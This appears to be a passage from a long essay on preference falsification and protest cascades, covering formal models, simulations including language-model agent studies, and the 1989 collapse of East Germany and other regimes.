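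The equation has three solutions between 0 and 1. The last two columns below follow from the cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Average number who join | Chance that the revolt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.036 | 0.4 | About 0.5% |
| 0.282 | 2.8 | About 57% |

In every row, all ten people want the regime to fall, and the burden of joining falls within the same range. Only their expectations of one another differ. If nobody expects anyone else to join, joining is pointless even for someone who would bear almost no burden.

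The middle solution works like the tipping point in Kuran's model. If people think each of the others has a 5 percent chance of joining, joining is worthwhile at any cost up to 0.063, so participation grows. If they think the chance is 3 percent, the limit is 0.026, and participation shrinks toward zero.

Lohmann was answering the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who thought people join protests because they overestimate their own influence. In the game, overestimating it by 10 percent raises the highest cutoff from 0.282 to 0.297. The solution at zero does not change, so this overconfidence cannot start a revolt among people who are sure that nobody else will come.

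Opp's evidence came from a survey of 1,300 citizens of Leipzig in late 1990. Many of them reported a belief in their own influence, and Lohmann replied that this belief might have been correct. She also doubted that they would have given the same answers if the revolution had failed.

Lohmann's first reply is convincing for ten people but much less so for a city. If the game had 1,000 players and needed 300 to protest, nobody's chance of being decisive could exceed about 3 percent. But the cutoff would have to be about 30 percent to bring out 300 people, so only the quiet solution would remain. Lohmann accepted that crowds of tens or hundreds of thousands are the main difficulty for such theories. Kuran avoids this difficulty by assuming that people find honesty rewarding in itself.

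Her ten players also decide at the same time, while real protesters can wait. Battaglini and Palfrey model participation over time in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*. Early participation raises everyone's expectation of success, but people are tempted to hold back, both to let others do the work and to see how many come. If too many wait, the slow start can lower expectations and cause the protest to fail.

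### How far people dissent

Lohmann argues that moderates matter because onlookers learn from them. Michaeli and Spiro argue that moderates act first in some revolutions because mild critics risk less. If both are right, a government that tolerates mild criticism but crushes harsh criticism allows speech from the critics onlookers find most persuasive.

In the general version of their model, a person with private view t chooses a public stance s to minimise

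|s − t|^α + K|s − R|^β,

where the first term is discomfort, the second is punishment, R is the government's policy and K its strength. Extremists lead with harsh criticism when β is below both 1 and α. Moderates lead when α is below both 1 and β.

A third pattern appears when both exponents are at least 1 and at least one exceeds 1. If both equal 2, each person voices a share 1/(1 + K) of their disagreement. That share is a fifth when K is 4 and rises to half when K falls to 1. The same people are dissenting, but each is voicing more of their disagreement, so an observer who only counted dissenters would miss the change. Michaeli and Spiro see this pattern in the protests on Tiananmen Square in 1989 and in those that brought down South Korea's President Rhee in 1960.

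The model may also explain why some revolts stall. Suppose that private views are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the government stands at −0.3, and extremists lead the revolt. If only people more than 1 away from the government speak out, they make up 15 percent of the public and are all on the right. If the distance drops to 0.5, half the public speaks out, including some on the left. The government may survive a revolt that draws on only one side, because it gathers recruits slowly and is much easier to stop than one that draws on both. Michaeli and Spiro give the example of Francisco Madero, a centrist president of Mexico who faced rebels on both sides soon after his election in 1911 and fell within fifteen months.

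In all these models, a given lie stays equally uncomfortable however often a person tells it. *Addicted to Conforming* (Zulfiqar, 2026) argues that each misrepresentation makes the next one less uncomfortable. If this is right, people who have lived under a regime for decades may need a bigger push to speak honestly than people who have just begun to pretend.

### Repression that the public does not see

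Onlookers can learn from a protest only if they find out it happened. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) models a government that can hide what it does to its opponents. Activists first decide whether to organise. If they do, the government can make concessions or repress them, and if it represses them, it can spend resources to keep this secret. The public then decides whether to protest. A protest succeeds only if organised activists are there to sustain it.

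The public is unsure whether activists exist and whether their success would make life better or worse. People who see neither concessions nor repression can't tell whether there is no opposition or the police have quietly arrested its leaders. If they see repression, they learn that an opposition exists. A government that fears the spread of protest therefore has a reason to hide its violence, even though showing it might frighten people.

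When repression becomes easier to conceal, a government can look more tolerant while repressing more. For example, if 100 groups of activists organise, the government might repress 40 openly and 10 in secret. After concealment becomes easier, it might repress 15 openly and 55 in secret. Visible repression would fall from 40 groups to 15, while the total would rise from 50 to 70. Titova and colleagues found a negative correlation between open and concealed repression in the Brazilian truth commission's records of the military dictatorship, which told its torturers to "press hard without leaving marks".

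Fear of prison can also stop activists from organising, which leaves the government with nobody to arrest. Even a complete record of arrests would therefore understate how much repression shapes behaviour.

Titova and colleagues then estimated monthly repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025. Visible repression rose, while their estimate of the total stayed near its maximum. This suggests that the earlier years looked milder because more of the repression was hidden. But they infer the hidden part from visible repression and surveys of public opinion about activists. If Russians conceal sympathy for activists from pollsters, this preference falsification will distort the estimates.

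### Crowds on a computer

Simulations let researchers run the same uprising hundreds of times, which history does not allow. Granovetter's people are perfectly consistent: someone with a threshold of 25 percent never moves at 24 and always moves at 25. Macy and Evtushenko made them slightly erratic. In their version, a person's chance of acting is

1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already acting, and m sets how consistent people are. Macy and Evtushenko mostly used m = 0.2, which makes people depart from their thresholds about 3 percent of the time on average. People could also drop out again.

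The simulations used 100 crowds of 100 people, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the spread at which Granovetter had found outcomes most sensitive to luck. When people behaved perfectly consistently, a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people were slightly erratic, every crowd reached full participation within 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 took about 10 rounds, while crowds of 10 remained hard to predict.

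Randomness helps a riot spread by filling gaps in the chain of thresholds. If nobody has a threshold of 1, someone with a threshold of 2 or 3 may act early and keep the riot growing. Randomness can also supply the first rioter, which Macy and Evtushenko call spontaneous instigation. In a completely quiet crowd, a person with a threshold of 25 has a 0.7 percent chance of acting in any round, so among 100 such people there is about an even chance that at least one will. People dropping out at random never ruined a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

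These results qualify the lesson that a failed protest is weak evidence of the public mood. In a large crowd with plenty of time, failure is better evidence that people were unwilling to act. But the simulated rioters face no police, so someone who acts too early can stop in the next round, whereas under a dictatorship that person may be imprisoned. Everyone in the simulation can also see how many others are acting, which a censor would try to prevent.

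Political scientists have tested Kuran's theory with an agent-based model, a simulation of many individuals who each follow simple rules. They placed citizens with stronger and weaker inclinations to dissent on a grid and varied each one's "zone of knowledge", the part of the population whose behaviour that person could observe. Cascades were rare but sweeping, as Kuran's theory implies. Their likelihood and extent depended considerably more on how little early followers could see than on the first movers.

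A protest can look larger to people who see only those around them. If two of a person's eight neighbours are protesting, someone who watches only those neighbours sees 25 percent of people in revolt, while someone who watches the whole country may see a share close to zero. In a related simulation, *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) found that a few fanatics could set off a cascade of support for a norm that most people disliked when people saw only their immediate neighbours, but not when everyone could see everyone else. Limited visibility can therefore help a small group impose a false consensus as well as break one.

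In *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, Makowsky and Rubin (2013) found more preference falsification where authority was centralised and less where people's social networks reached further. More falsification left more to reveal, which made cascades larger. Wider networks do not always mean smaller upheavals, however. A German simulation study, *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!*, found that people underestimate the potential for political change in societies where they move around little. Over time, critics of the regime came to rate that potential higher than their less discontented neighbours did.

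All these programs show what would follow if people behaved in a certain way. It is much harder to check whether people do behave that way because, as Brummitt and colleagues note, the models depend on private preferences, identity and the discomfort of inconsistency. Cascade models can also mislead, as Slee (2012) argues in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*. They treat protest as a problem of mutual assurance that can be solved if information is easy enough to get, which made it tempting to credit social media with the Arab uprisings of 2011. A simulation that contains only people and information cannot show what effect organisations, loyalties or soldiers would have had.

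### Language models that keep quiet

Researchers have recently begun to replace these simple rules with language models, the technology behind chatbots, because they can converse in an assigned role. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) tested eight models in 100 invented situations, such as a staff meeting about a return to the office. Each situation had 20 agents running on the same model. YS told 16 of them that they privately opposed a policy and the other four that they supported it. After two rounds of discussion, one message expressed serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same. Two more rounds followed.

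Depending on the model, between 64 and 94 percent of the private opponents at first conformed in public. YS counted a cascade when open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. Cascades occurred in 0 to 26 percent of situations for seven of the models, and in 48 percent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

YS also tried stronger messages on four models. Oddly, a claim that several people privately agreed often worked better than a claim that an anonymous poll had found 80 percent opposed, which was the true figure.

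| Model | Cascades after one agent voices concerns | After a claim that several others agree | After a claim that 80% are opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 64% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 47% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 10% | 8% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

YS concludes that simulations with language models may make social norms look more stable than they are. The differences between models support a narrower warning, that the choice of model alone could make a simulated society rigid or volatile. More capable models were neither more nor less conformist.

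It is less clear that the agents were in pluralistic ignorance. When YS privately asked GPT-4o-mini's agents what share of the group opposed the policy, their average answer was 66 percent. This was an underestimate, but most of them knew they were in the majority and conformed anyway. The figures for Kimi-K2.7 cannot all be right, because its agents' average estimate was 42 percent but only 0.1 percent of them reportedly gave an estimate below 50.

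The instructions also pushed the agents toward conformity by describing the group as supportive of the policy and telling opponents to try to fit in. When YS removed both instructions, conformity was still between 52 and 92 percent, so they do not explain all of it. But the agents still read that a boss or a respected neighbour had endorsed the policy, and the keyword-based scoring counted neutral remarks as conformity.

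The agents have little in common with citizens deciding whether to defy a ruler. Their private opinions came from a prompt, they suffered nothing by hiding them, and nobody would have punished them for speaking. It is also unclear whether they were unusually timid, since most lone dissenters in human history have also failed to start a cascade. YS leaves a comparison with human groups in the same situations to future work.

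## The record of 1989 in East Germany and its neighbours

The communist government of East Germany (the German Democratic Republic, or GDR) survived a mass revolt in June 1953 and fell to another in 1989. According to Lohmann (1994) in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, 500,000 people took part in the 1953 revolt before Soviet troops and East German police crushed it. The authorities announced 25 deaths, but Lohmann notes that archives opened after German unification suggest hundreds may have died. East Germans then held no mass demonstrations until the autumn of 1989.

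East Germans appeared loyal in public. In the GDR's fortieth year, about 2.3 million people aged 14 to 25, almost 80 percent of the age group, belonged to the Free German Youth, the only youth organisation the state allowed. Television showed cheerful young people waving to the party leader, Erich Honecker, as they marched past. The Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Thüringen, a public agency for civic education, remarks that such scenes made party rule seem more secure than ever. Yet Kowalczuk, Segert and colleagues (2019) write in *Das letzte Jahr der DDR* that most East Germans entered 1989 without hope.

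That summer, East Germans began to leave. Hungary had taken down its border fence with Austria, and East Germans on holiday in Hungary crossed to the West. Thousands more camped in the West German embassy in Prague until a deal let them leave by train. Lohmann cites a survey, taken that winter, of people who had left between August and November. Of those looking for work, 35 percent had not found any, and 19 percent of the whole sample were thinking of going back. Because emigrants accepted such hardship, their leaving revealed more about what they wanted than ticking a box would have.

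In *Exit, voice and the fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), the economist Albert Hirschman compared the flight through Hungary with the resistance at home. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* names both as main causes of the collapse, and Lohmann thinks they complemented each other. Emigration could have protected the government by removing its angriest critics, but someone whose neighbours had abandoned their flat and jobs now knew what those neighbours thought of the GDR, and might wonder who else felt the same.

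### Leipzig's Mondays

Leipzig's St Nicholas Church had held prayers for peace on Mondays since the early 1980s. On 4 September 1989, activists came out of the service with banners demanding freedom to travel. The police held back because foreign visitors were in town for the trade fair. A week later they arrested 120 people outside the church, and many activists received prison sentences of several months.

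On 25 September, police blocked the way from the church to the market. According to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989*, the crowd went the other way, met people who had been waiting in the side streets, and marched along the city's ring road for the first time. The police were evidently surprised and did nothing. Much as Granovetter's theory would predict, the people in the side streets had come close enough to watch but did not march until others did.

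Most of the figures below come from *Montagsdemonstrationen 1989*, a teaching resource from Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb). The lower figure for 23 October is from German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*, and the higher one for 6 November is from the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *November 6, 1989*.

| Monday | Marchers in Leipzig | Circumstances |
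|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 | First march on the ring road |
| 2 October | Up to 20,000 | Some injuries; first chants of "We are the people" |
| 9 October | 70,000 | Security forces ready to attack, but they hold back |
| 16 October | 120,000 | First reports on East German television |
| 23 October | 250,000 to 300,000 | Egon Krenz has just replaced Honecker |
| 6 November | 300,000 to 500,000 | Pouring rain; marches in other cities too |

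Turnout roughly tripled between 25 September and 2 October, and more than tripled again by 9 October. These two increases are the best evidence for a cascade, because marching had not become visibly safer. Police had used massive violence against demonstrators elsewhere on 7 October, the GDR's fortieth anniversary, and the official news had described the demonstrators as rioters and mobs. Increases after 9 October are harder to interpret, because either the larger crowd or the end of government attacks could have drawn more people out.

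For the march of 9 October, the state gathered about 8,000 police and armed units. Six prominent Leipzigers, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three local party officials, appealed for calm. According to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's timeline, the regime had to retreat at 6.35 that evening. *Monday demonstrations*, from Chronik der Wende, a German broadcaster's history of the period, credits both the marchers' presence of mind and the party leadership's restraint. It adds that communist countries had always put down comparable protests by force.

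The bpb calls 9 October the day on which the revolution became irreversible. It also reports that the leadership was still considering a state of emergency at the end of the month, so nobody could safely have made that judgment at the time. But the change of policy soon became public. On 17 October the party newspapers reported, in a short notice whose place on the page was ordered from above, that tens of thousands of citizens had demonstrated in Leipzig without disturbances. East Germans who read a newspaper now knew about the marches and that the government had chosen not to call the marchers a mob.

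The largest demonstration of the autumn drew at least half a million people in East Berlin on 4 November. Five days later a party spokesman announced new travel rules and mistakenly said they applied at once. Huge crowds went to the border crossings. The introduction to Major's *Excerpt from Behind the Berlin Wall* (2014) recounts how Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one crossing, ignored his orders and opened the gate. The GDR ceased to exist on 3 October 1990, when its territory joined West Germany.

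### Had East Germans been hiding their views?

Kuran argued in *Now out of Never* (1991) that the people of eastern Europe had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising, giving governments they privately despised "an aura of invincibility".

If Kuran was right, private opinion must have been far more hostile than public behaviour suggested. Unusually for a dictatorship, there are figures on this, because the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig had polled young East Germans since the 1960s. Respondents filled in written questionnaires in groups, so that nobody could trace an answer to one person. The institute usually sampled more than 1,000 people, chosen at random within large units such as state enterprises and school districts, but the samples did not represent the country's youth as a whole. Secrecy rules kept the political results from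 the public until autumn 1989. The institute's director, Walter Friedrich (1990), published many of them in *Mentalitätswandlungen der Jugend in der DDR*, and Kuran used tables that Friedrich had compiled.

| Young East Germans who... | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| felt strongly attached to the GDR (apprentices) | 51% (1985) | 18% (October 1988) |
| felt strongly attached to the GDR (students) | 70% (1985) | 34% (February 1989) |
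| fully believed socialism would triumph worldwide (apprentices) | 50% (1984) | 3% (October 1989) |
| fully believed socialism would triumph worldwide (students) | 68% (1983) | 15% (May 1989) |
| identified little or not at all with the ruling party (apprentices) | 21% (1986) | 53% (spring 1989) |
| identified strongly with the ruling party (party members) | 81% (1986) | 48% (spring 1989) |

A separate internal report, Heublein's *SIL Vergleichsuntersuchung 1988*, found a similar change among students. The share who felt very strongly attached to the GDR fell from 52 percent in 1983 to 31 percent in 1988.

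These polls support part of Kuran's account and complicate the rest. By the spring of 1989, half of young workers and apprentices rejected the party in an anonymous questionnaire, while hardly anyone did so on the street. But in 1985, only 6 percent of apprentices and 2 percent of students had reported little or no attachment to the GDR. If those answers were honest, most young East Germans turned against the state within about three years and hid their opposition for less time than that, not for decades.

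The answers may not have been honest, because young people filling in a form alongside classmates or colleagues might have doubted the promise of anonymity. If so, some of the later decline might reflect growing candour. Friedrich expected readers to find the results up to 1986 hard to believe, but insisted they were credible. He warned that people who had broken with the old system might be misremembering their pasts. He was defending his own institute's work, but his respondents did give unwelcome answers on some subjects. In the 1970s only about 10 percent of students were fully satisfied with the state's information policy. In early 1988, just 4 percent of young people said the official media's picture of the GDR fully matched their own experience.

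The best evidence that young people were pretending is a remark in a confidential memorandum. Friedrich sent it in November 1988 to Krenz, then a senior party leader, to describe the growing distance between young people and the state. In the memorandum, *Der Direktor des Zentralinstituts für Jugendforschung (Leipzig) äußert sich zur zunehmenden Entfremdung* (1988), Friedrich wrote that young people would certainly leave the Free German Youth en masse if leaving had no consequences. At the time, 80 percent of the country's youth were members.

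The institute asked tenth-grade pupils in Leipzig whether the state exercised power in the way they thought right. A quarter said no in 1981, 49 percent in 1988 and 85 percent at the end of October 1989, after the marches had begun. Lohmann's theory that protests teach people about their government could explain some of the final rise, but so could relief at being able to answer truthfully, and the polls can't separate the two.

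Not everyone who wanted the party out of power wanted to abolish the country. In March 1989, 56 percent of pupils in one study fully agreed that they felt like GDR citizens. The figure was 72 percent in November, after Honecker had left office, and 44 percent by February 1990. The answer scale changed between March and November, so those two figures are not exactly comparable. Friedrich thought that the November figure reflected brief hopes for a reformed socialism. Marchers in Leipzig had been chanting "We are the people" for six weeks before banners calling for a united Germany appeared on 13 November. The idea that East Germans had always secretly wanted unification and finally said so would not explain this order of events.

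### Who knew, and who was surprised

Kuran's claim that the regimes had misled themselves also needs qualifying. Friedrich had told Krenz that subordinates still made reports look better as they passed them up. He correctly predicted that, without a new approach, people would move away from the party "in a threatening extent" within one to three years. The leaders of the Free German Youth prepared their own warning about the mood of the young for the Politburo, the party's top body. That warning, in Aurich's *Einschätzung der politischen Lage unter der Jugend der DDR*, is dated the day of the decisive march. In Czechoslovakia, the state's bulletin of opinion research carried a reminder to readers not to show it even to friends.

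Some officials therefore knew more about private opinion than ordinary citizens did. But they could not look up whether people would act on those opinions, because that depended on what each citizen expected the others to do. In his memorandum, Friedrich foresaw disappointment, confrontation or resignation, but not a march of 70,000 people on Leipzig's ring road.

Outsiders expected even less. In 1989, only 6 percent of West Germans were certain that the two German states would unite in the foreseeable future, and another 17 percent thought it probable, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*. Even specialists in East Germany failed to keep up with changing attitudes. Friedrich admitted that his institute had dropped a question about regional identity from its February 1990 survey because the researchers had not expected people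 to start caring again about being Saxon or Thuringian.

The main source on the marchers' motives is the survey of 1,300 Leipzigers behind Opp's dispute with Lohmann, which Opp, Voss and Gern used in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*. The researchers also interviewed 209 members of opposition groups. In *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* (1993), Opp and Gern used the same survey and found that political discontent, weighted by how much influence people thought they had, mattered most of the incentives they tested.

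Lohmann called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling" because the respondents already knew that the marches had succeeded. She also pointed out that survey answers change with the wording and order of the questions, and that respondents face no consequences for answering carelessly. Opp replied that one could still learn more about the protesters' attitudes from the survey than from her formal model, which he thought used unrealistic assumptions and no data.

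Opp is right that a model can't show what people in Leipzig believed. But Lohmann's objection about hindsight is most damaging to the finding Opp cares about most, that people believed in their own influence. Someone who marched and won can easily come to remember expecting it to work. Respondents in a newly free city also had something to gain from having been brave. Memories of simpler things, such as whether a friend came, are probably more reliable. Diaries from the time are better still, and Lohmann used them to judge how dangerous participants thought each march was.

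### Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Romania

Four of East Germany's allies also lost their communist governments in 1989. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran used preference falsification to explain the collapses across the whole region, but it fits some of these countries much better than others.

Preference falsification fits Poland worst. Solidarity, an independent trade union, had 10 million members when the army imposed martial law in December 1981 and detained about 5,000 activists. After that, it was plain that many Poles opposed the government. The regime later opened round-table talks with the opposition, the two sides reached an agreement in April 1989, and Poland voted on 4 June. The speed of the settlement still amazed close observers such as Timothy Garton Ash. A regime's fall can therefore be surprising even where opposition is open, so surprise alone is weak evidence that people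 had been hiding their opposition.

Hungary also changed by negotiation, with few street protests. Its round table ran to 300 sessions over three months, and the historians Kotkin and Gross write in *Uncivil Society* that the regime was at first negotiating with itself. Many Hungarian communists had lost interest in preserving the system. Some hoped to become property owners, and a larger number had come to favour multiparty politics. The opposition was so small that reformers inside the party helped to strengthen it, partly to have someone to negotiate with.

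In Czechoslovakia, mass protest brought about the change, in a pattern that closely fits Kuran's theory. At the start of 1989 the security service counted no more than 500 active dissidents, with a core of about 60. On 28 October some 10,000 people gathered on Prague's Wenceslas Square. On 19 November, after police had beaten student demonstrators, 200,000 gathered there. Eight days later about a million people joined a general strike. The dissidents could not plausibly have converted a million people that quickly, so a great many of the strikers must already have been unhappy with the regime, or nearly so.

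Romania too had a tiny opposition, and large street protests. It was the bloodiest case, with an official count of 1,104 dead. Most of them died after 22 December, the day the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital. Kotkin and Gross group Romania with East Germany as countries where crowds mobilised almost without organisation. They regard Poland, which people often take as the model for 1989, as the exception.

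### Moscow and the debt

According to The Nation's *Empire Falls*, the Soviet Union had installed most of these governments, and its soldiers had defended them. Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to keep defending them best explains why they fell in the same year. Hidden opposition alone can't explain this timing, because citizens in five countries with different histories and grievances would not all have reached their tipping points within a few months by coincidence.

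In Kuran's model, the loss of Soviet backing lowers the expected punishment for dissent, and Lohmann cites German research that found evidence of such an effect in the GDR. The two explanations are therefore compatible, but neither is enough alone. Gorbachev's policy had been visible for years before the autumn of 1989, so it can't explain why turnout in Leipzig tripled from one Monday to the next. The 1953 revolt made opposition visible too, with more participants than most estimates give for Leipzig's largest march, but it failed because Moscow was willing to use its army.

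Kuran added that the speed of the revolutions may have helped to keep the Soviet army from intervening, though this is speculative. With more time, Soviet hardliners might have removed Gorbachev and sent in troops.

Gorbachev also affected what people wanted. At the end of 1988, 83 percent of young people in Friedrich's polls expressed sympathy for him, and among party members the figure was 90 percent. Praising the leader of the GDR's most important ally was a fairly safe way to criticise Honecker, who resisted Gorbachev's reforms.

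Economic failure is the other large background cause. Kotkin and Gross argue that the communist governments borrowed from the West to buy consumer goods, could not repay, and borrowed more to cover the debts, much like a Ponzi scheme. Kopstein, in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, adds that workers had long resisted in everyday ways and were not powerless, even though they lacked a political voice. These accounts help explain why young people stopped believing in socialism and why officials lost confidence in it. But the debts and everyday resistance went on for years without mass protests, so neither can explain why that changed in September.

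### Pastors, prisoners and friends

The East German state controlled the press, which did not report the early marches, so news of them had to travel by other routes. Johannes Buggle, Max Deter and Martin Lange studied one of these routes, the ties between Protestant pastors, in work described in the University of Potsdam's *Peaceful Revolution*. They reconstructed the careers of more than 1,600 pastors to find out which towns had pastors who knew each other, and compared these links with weekly records of protest in 645 towns and cities.

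If a pastor connected a town to another town, the chance of a protest there in the following week rose by 4.9 percentage points. Protests were rare, so this was an increase of more than 60 percent. The effect was stronger for links to Leipzig. Because rebellious pastors might have chosen to live in rebellious towns, the researchers looked only at ties from the pastors' first posts, which the church usually assigned. They estimate that without the network there would have been about 380 protests over ten weeks rather than 566.

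The pastors therefore account for perhaps a third of the protests. On this estimate, the other 380 would have happened anyway, but the study doesn't show whether they would have been enough to bring down the government. The networks also mattered most where people already had grievances, such as pollution or poor living conditions. This suggests that pastors helped discontent become visible and did not have to create it.

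Repression also built opposition networks. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, use local data from 1984 to 1989 to argue that jailing opponents encouraged protest, because prisoners met other dissidents inside and came out with the standing to lead. The arrests of 11 September in Leipzig also seem to have backfired, by prompting acts of solidarity across the country.

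None of these networks could order people onto the street. New Forum, the best-known opposition group, announced itself only on 21 September. About 3,000 people signed its appeal at once and more than 200,000 eventually, but Kotkin and Gross think that it played little part in events. Opp, Voss and Gern found that no group had organised the gathering of 9 October. Opp explained that none had to, since everyone in Leipzig knew that people met near St Nicholas Church on Mondays after the prayers. In a country without a free press, a fixed time and place helped people gather without a leader.

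### Did the party bring itself down?

Kotkin and Gross argue that the communist establishment ruined its own system by misruling it, and they reject the popular story that "civil society" defeated communism. In their view the establishment, which they call "uncivil society", was a society in a way that a few hundred dissidents were not. It consisted of party officials, police, army officers and the most privileged intellectuals, who with their families made up 5 to 7 percent of the population. They had their own schools, clubs and shops and controlled nearly all property. When Gorbachev changed the rules, the establishment either gave up, as in Hungary, or refused to and fell to what Kotkin and Gross call a political bank run.

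The system had few ways to contain small conflicts. The party had abolished independent unions and claimed that socialism had no social conflicts, so a strike over meat prices or a student protest about a banned play challenged the state itself. Promotion favoured obedient and mediocre people, who sent false reports upward. By 1989 officials controlled almost all the country's resources but could not correct ordinary mistakes.

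This explains Hungary more persuasively than anything in Kuran. On East Germany and Czechoslovakia, Kotkin and Gross disagree with Kuran less than their tone suggests, and the dispute is over whose loyalty mattered. Depositors in a bank run withdraw their money because they expect others to do so, and the bank looks sound until they start. Kuran describes the same mechanism, with loyalty in place of savings. Kotkin and Gross themselves describe "a cascade of activism" among previously inert people.

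In youth polls, strong identification with East Germany's ruling party among its own young members had fallen to 48 percent by the spring of 1989. The party had roughly 2.3 million members and candidates, and a significant proportion of them wanted change, according to research by Sabine Pannen cited in the University of Potsdam article. They did not dare to march on their own initiative. These members had been falsifying their preferences as much as ordinary citizens had, and some of them had weapons or commanded people who did.

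But hidden dissent inside the party cannot by itself explain why nobody fired on the crowd on the night of 9 October. An officer's private opinion of Honecker does not settle whether he will obey an order to fire, since even a convinced communist may refuse to shoot at his neighbours. The leadership may also have held back because Moscow would not rescue it, or because 70,000 people were too many to disperse without a massacre. All of these reasons favoured restraint, so we cannot tell from the outcome which one was decisive.

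In Romania the security forces did fire on crowds in December, but the protests continued. Ceaușescu fled only after the army had begun to change sides.

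## Other regimes that fell suddenly, and regimes that survived

Soldiers were as important outside eastern Europe as in Romania. Protesters forced out rulers in Iran in 1979, Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025, and rebels overthrew Syria's ruler in 2024. Regimes survived mass protests in China in 1989, Belarus in 2020 and Iran in January 2026.

| Case | What most observers expected | Earlier signs of opposition | What made dissent visible | What soldiers and officials did |
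|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1978–79 (fell) | The Shah would stay | Riots in 1963 | A year of marches and strikes | Fired on crowds, then declared neutrality |
| Tunisia, 2011 (fell) | Stability | A revolt in the mining region in 2008 | Protests after a street seller set himself on fire | Police fired; the army did not save the president |
| Egypt, 2011 (president fell) | Stability | Strikes and small protest movements | The occupation of Tahrir Square | The army refused to fire, then took power |
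| Bangladesh, 2024 (fell) | A fourth straight term for Sheikh Hasina | An election boycott | Student marches over job quotas | Police killed hundreds; the army finally held back |
| Syria, 2024 (fell) | Assad had won the civil war | The uprising of 2011 | A rebel offensive | The army abandoned its positions |
| Nepal, 2025 (government fell) | No upheaval | Open criticism in the press | A ban on social media, then police killings | The army did not defend the government |
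| China, 1989 (survived) | Secure party rule | Student protests in 1986 | Mourning for a reformist leader | One general refused; other units cleared Beijing |
| Belarus, 2020 (survived) | Routine re-election | Queues to sign for opposition candidates | An implausible election result | Police stayed loyal |
| Iran, 2026 (survived so far) | Opinion divided | Several earlier waves of protest | Marches over economic collapse | Killed thousands of protesters |

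### What Iranians wanted in 1978

The CIA remained confident in the Shah more than a year after its reassuring study of September 1977. The sociologist Charles Kurzman notes in *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004) that the CIA, in a secret analysis of October 1978, expected him to keep his throne for the foreseeable future. He lost it a hundred days later. Late that October, according to MuckRock's *Declassified CIA memo shows how long it took*, President Carter's national security adviser was still asking the agency who the Shah's opponents were and what they wanted.

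This failure is weaker evidence of preference falsification than it looks, because the Americans were not watching closely. *Policy Perception and Misperception* describes their intelligence on Iran as severely lacking from summer 1977 to autumn 1978. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, adds that Washington was busy with the Soviet Union and the Middle East and had long assumed that the Shah could cope alone.

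The Shah had more reason to pay attention. In a CIA post-mortem, Devlin and Jervis (1979) quote him wondering in May 1978 whether he was doing something wrong or the protesters were all crazy, and adding, "But there are so many of them." A month later, according to Kuran, he still thought the protesters belonged to a fanatical fringe.

Kuran's explanation is that many Iranians had been hiding their dislike of the Shah. *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (Kurzman 2004) argues that many had no settled wish to overthrow him until the revolution was under way. One of its examples is Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal critic of the Shah. In early September 1978, Bazargan favoured a constitutional monarchy and said he did not believe religious scholars could run a government. On 22 October he visited Khomeini near Paris and urged him to accept the Shah's offer of free elections. Khomeini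 refused, but Bazargan still joined him.

Kurzman also quotes a leftist woman who marched with millions and came to think that Islam was a great religion because it made all things possible. A man in Tehran described how his wife, whose biggest problem a year earlier had been clothes sent from London, became an Islamist activist. If such conversions were common, even a secret ballot in 1977 would not have predicted the revolution, because most of its eventual supporters did not yet want it.

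A few striking stories cannot show how common such changes of mind were. Bazargan may have changed his mind only about what was possible, since he had objected in Paris that the Americans would never allow a revolution. Some of Kurzman's other witnesses fit Kuran's theory well. A worker at a cement factory near Isfahan said he spoke up once he was certain that the people were not for the Shah. Another demonstrator recalled that after the shootings of 8 September people lost their fear and "expressed their inside on the outside". The crowds probably included both converts and people who had loathed the Shah for years.

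Kurzman's argument is a stronger objection to using thresholds for prediction. To measure thresholds, a pollster would have to ask people how large a protest would need to be before they joined it. In 1977 most Iranians would have been too frightened to answer, but Kurzman doubts that they could have answered even in complete safety. Their choice would have depended on things they could not yet imagine, such as which side each of their relatives would take. Kurzman, who studies revolutions, says he could not answer the question about his own country.

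Granovetter's theory does not require people to know their own thresholds. But if a march changes what the marchers want, it also changes their thresholds, so a survey taken before the march is soon out of date.

Kurzman also disputes Kuran's claim that the Shah's reforms encouraged protest by making it safer. He found a handful of comments by liberal critics about new opportunities, all from before the Shah cracked down in November 1977. During 1978 Iranians still feared the army but protested anyway. Khomeini's agents in Tehran were so worried that they kept no written records until they had won.

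Kurzman and Kuran agree that people watched one another closely. In surveys of Dutch trade unionists, West German opponents of nuclear power and East Germans in 1989, people who expected larger protests were more likely to take part. This fits a cascade, though people already eager to protest may have assumed that others were too. The Danny Reviews review of *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* quotes Kurzman's conclusion that people judge whether a movement can win "in real time, during moments of confusion", and that such judgments can be self-fulfilling.

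### Soldiers who would not save the ruler

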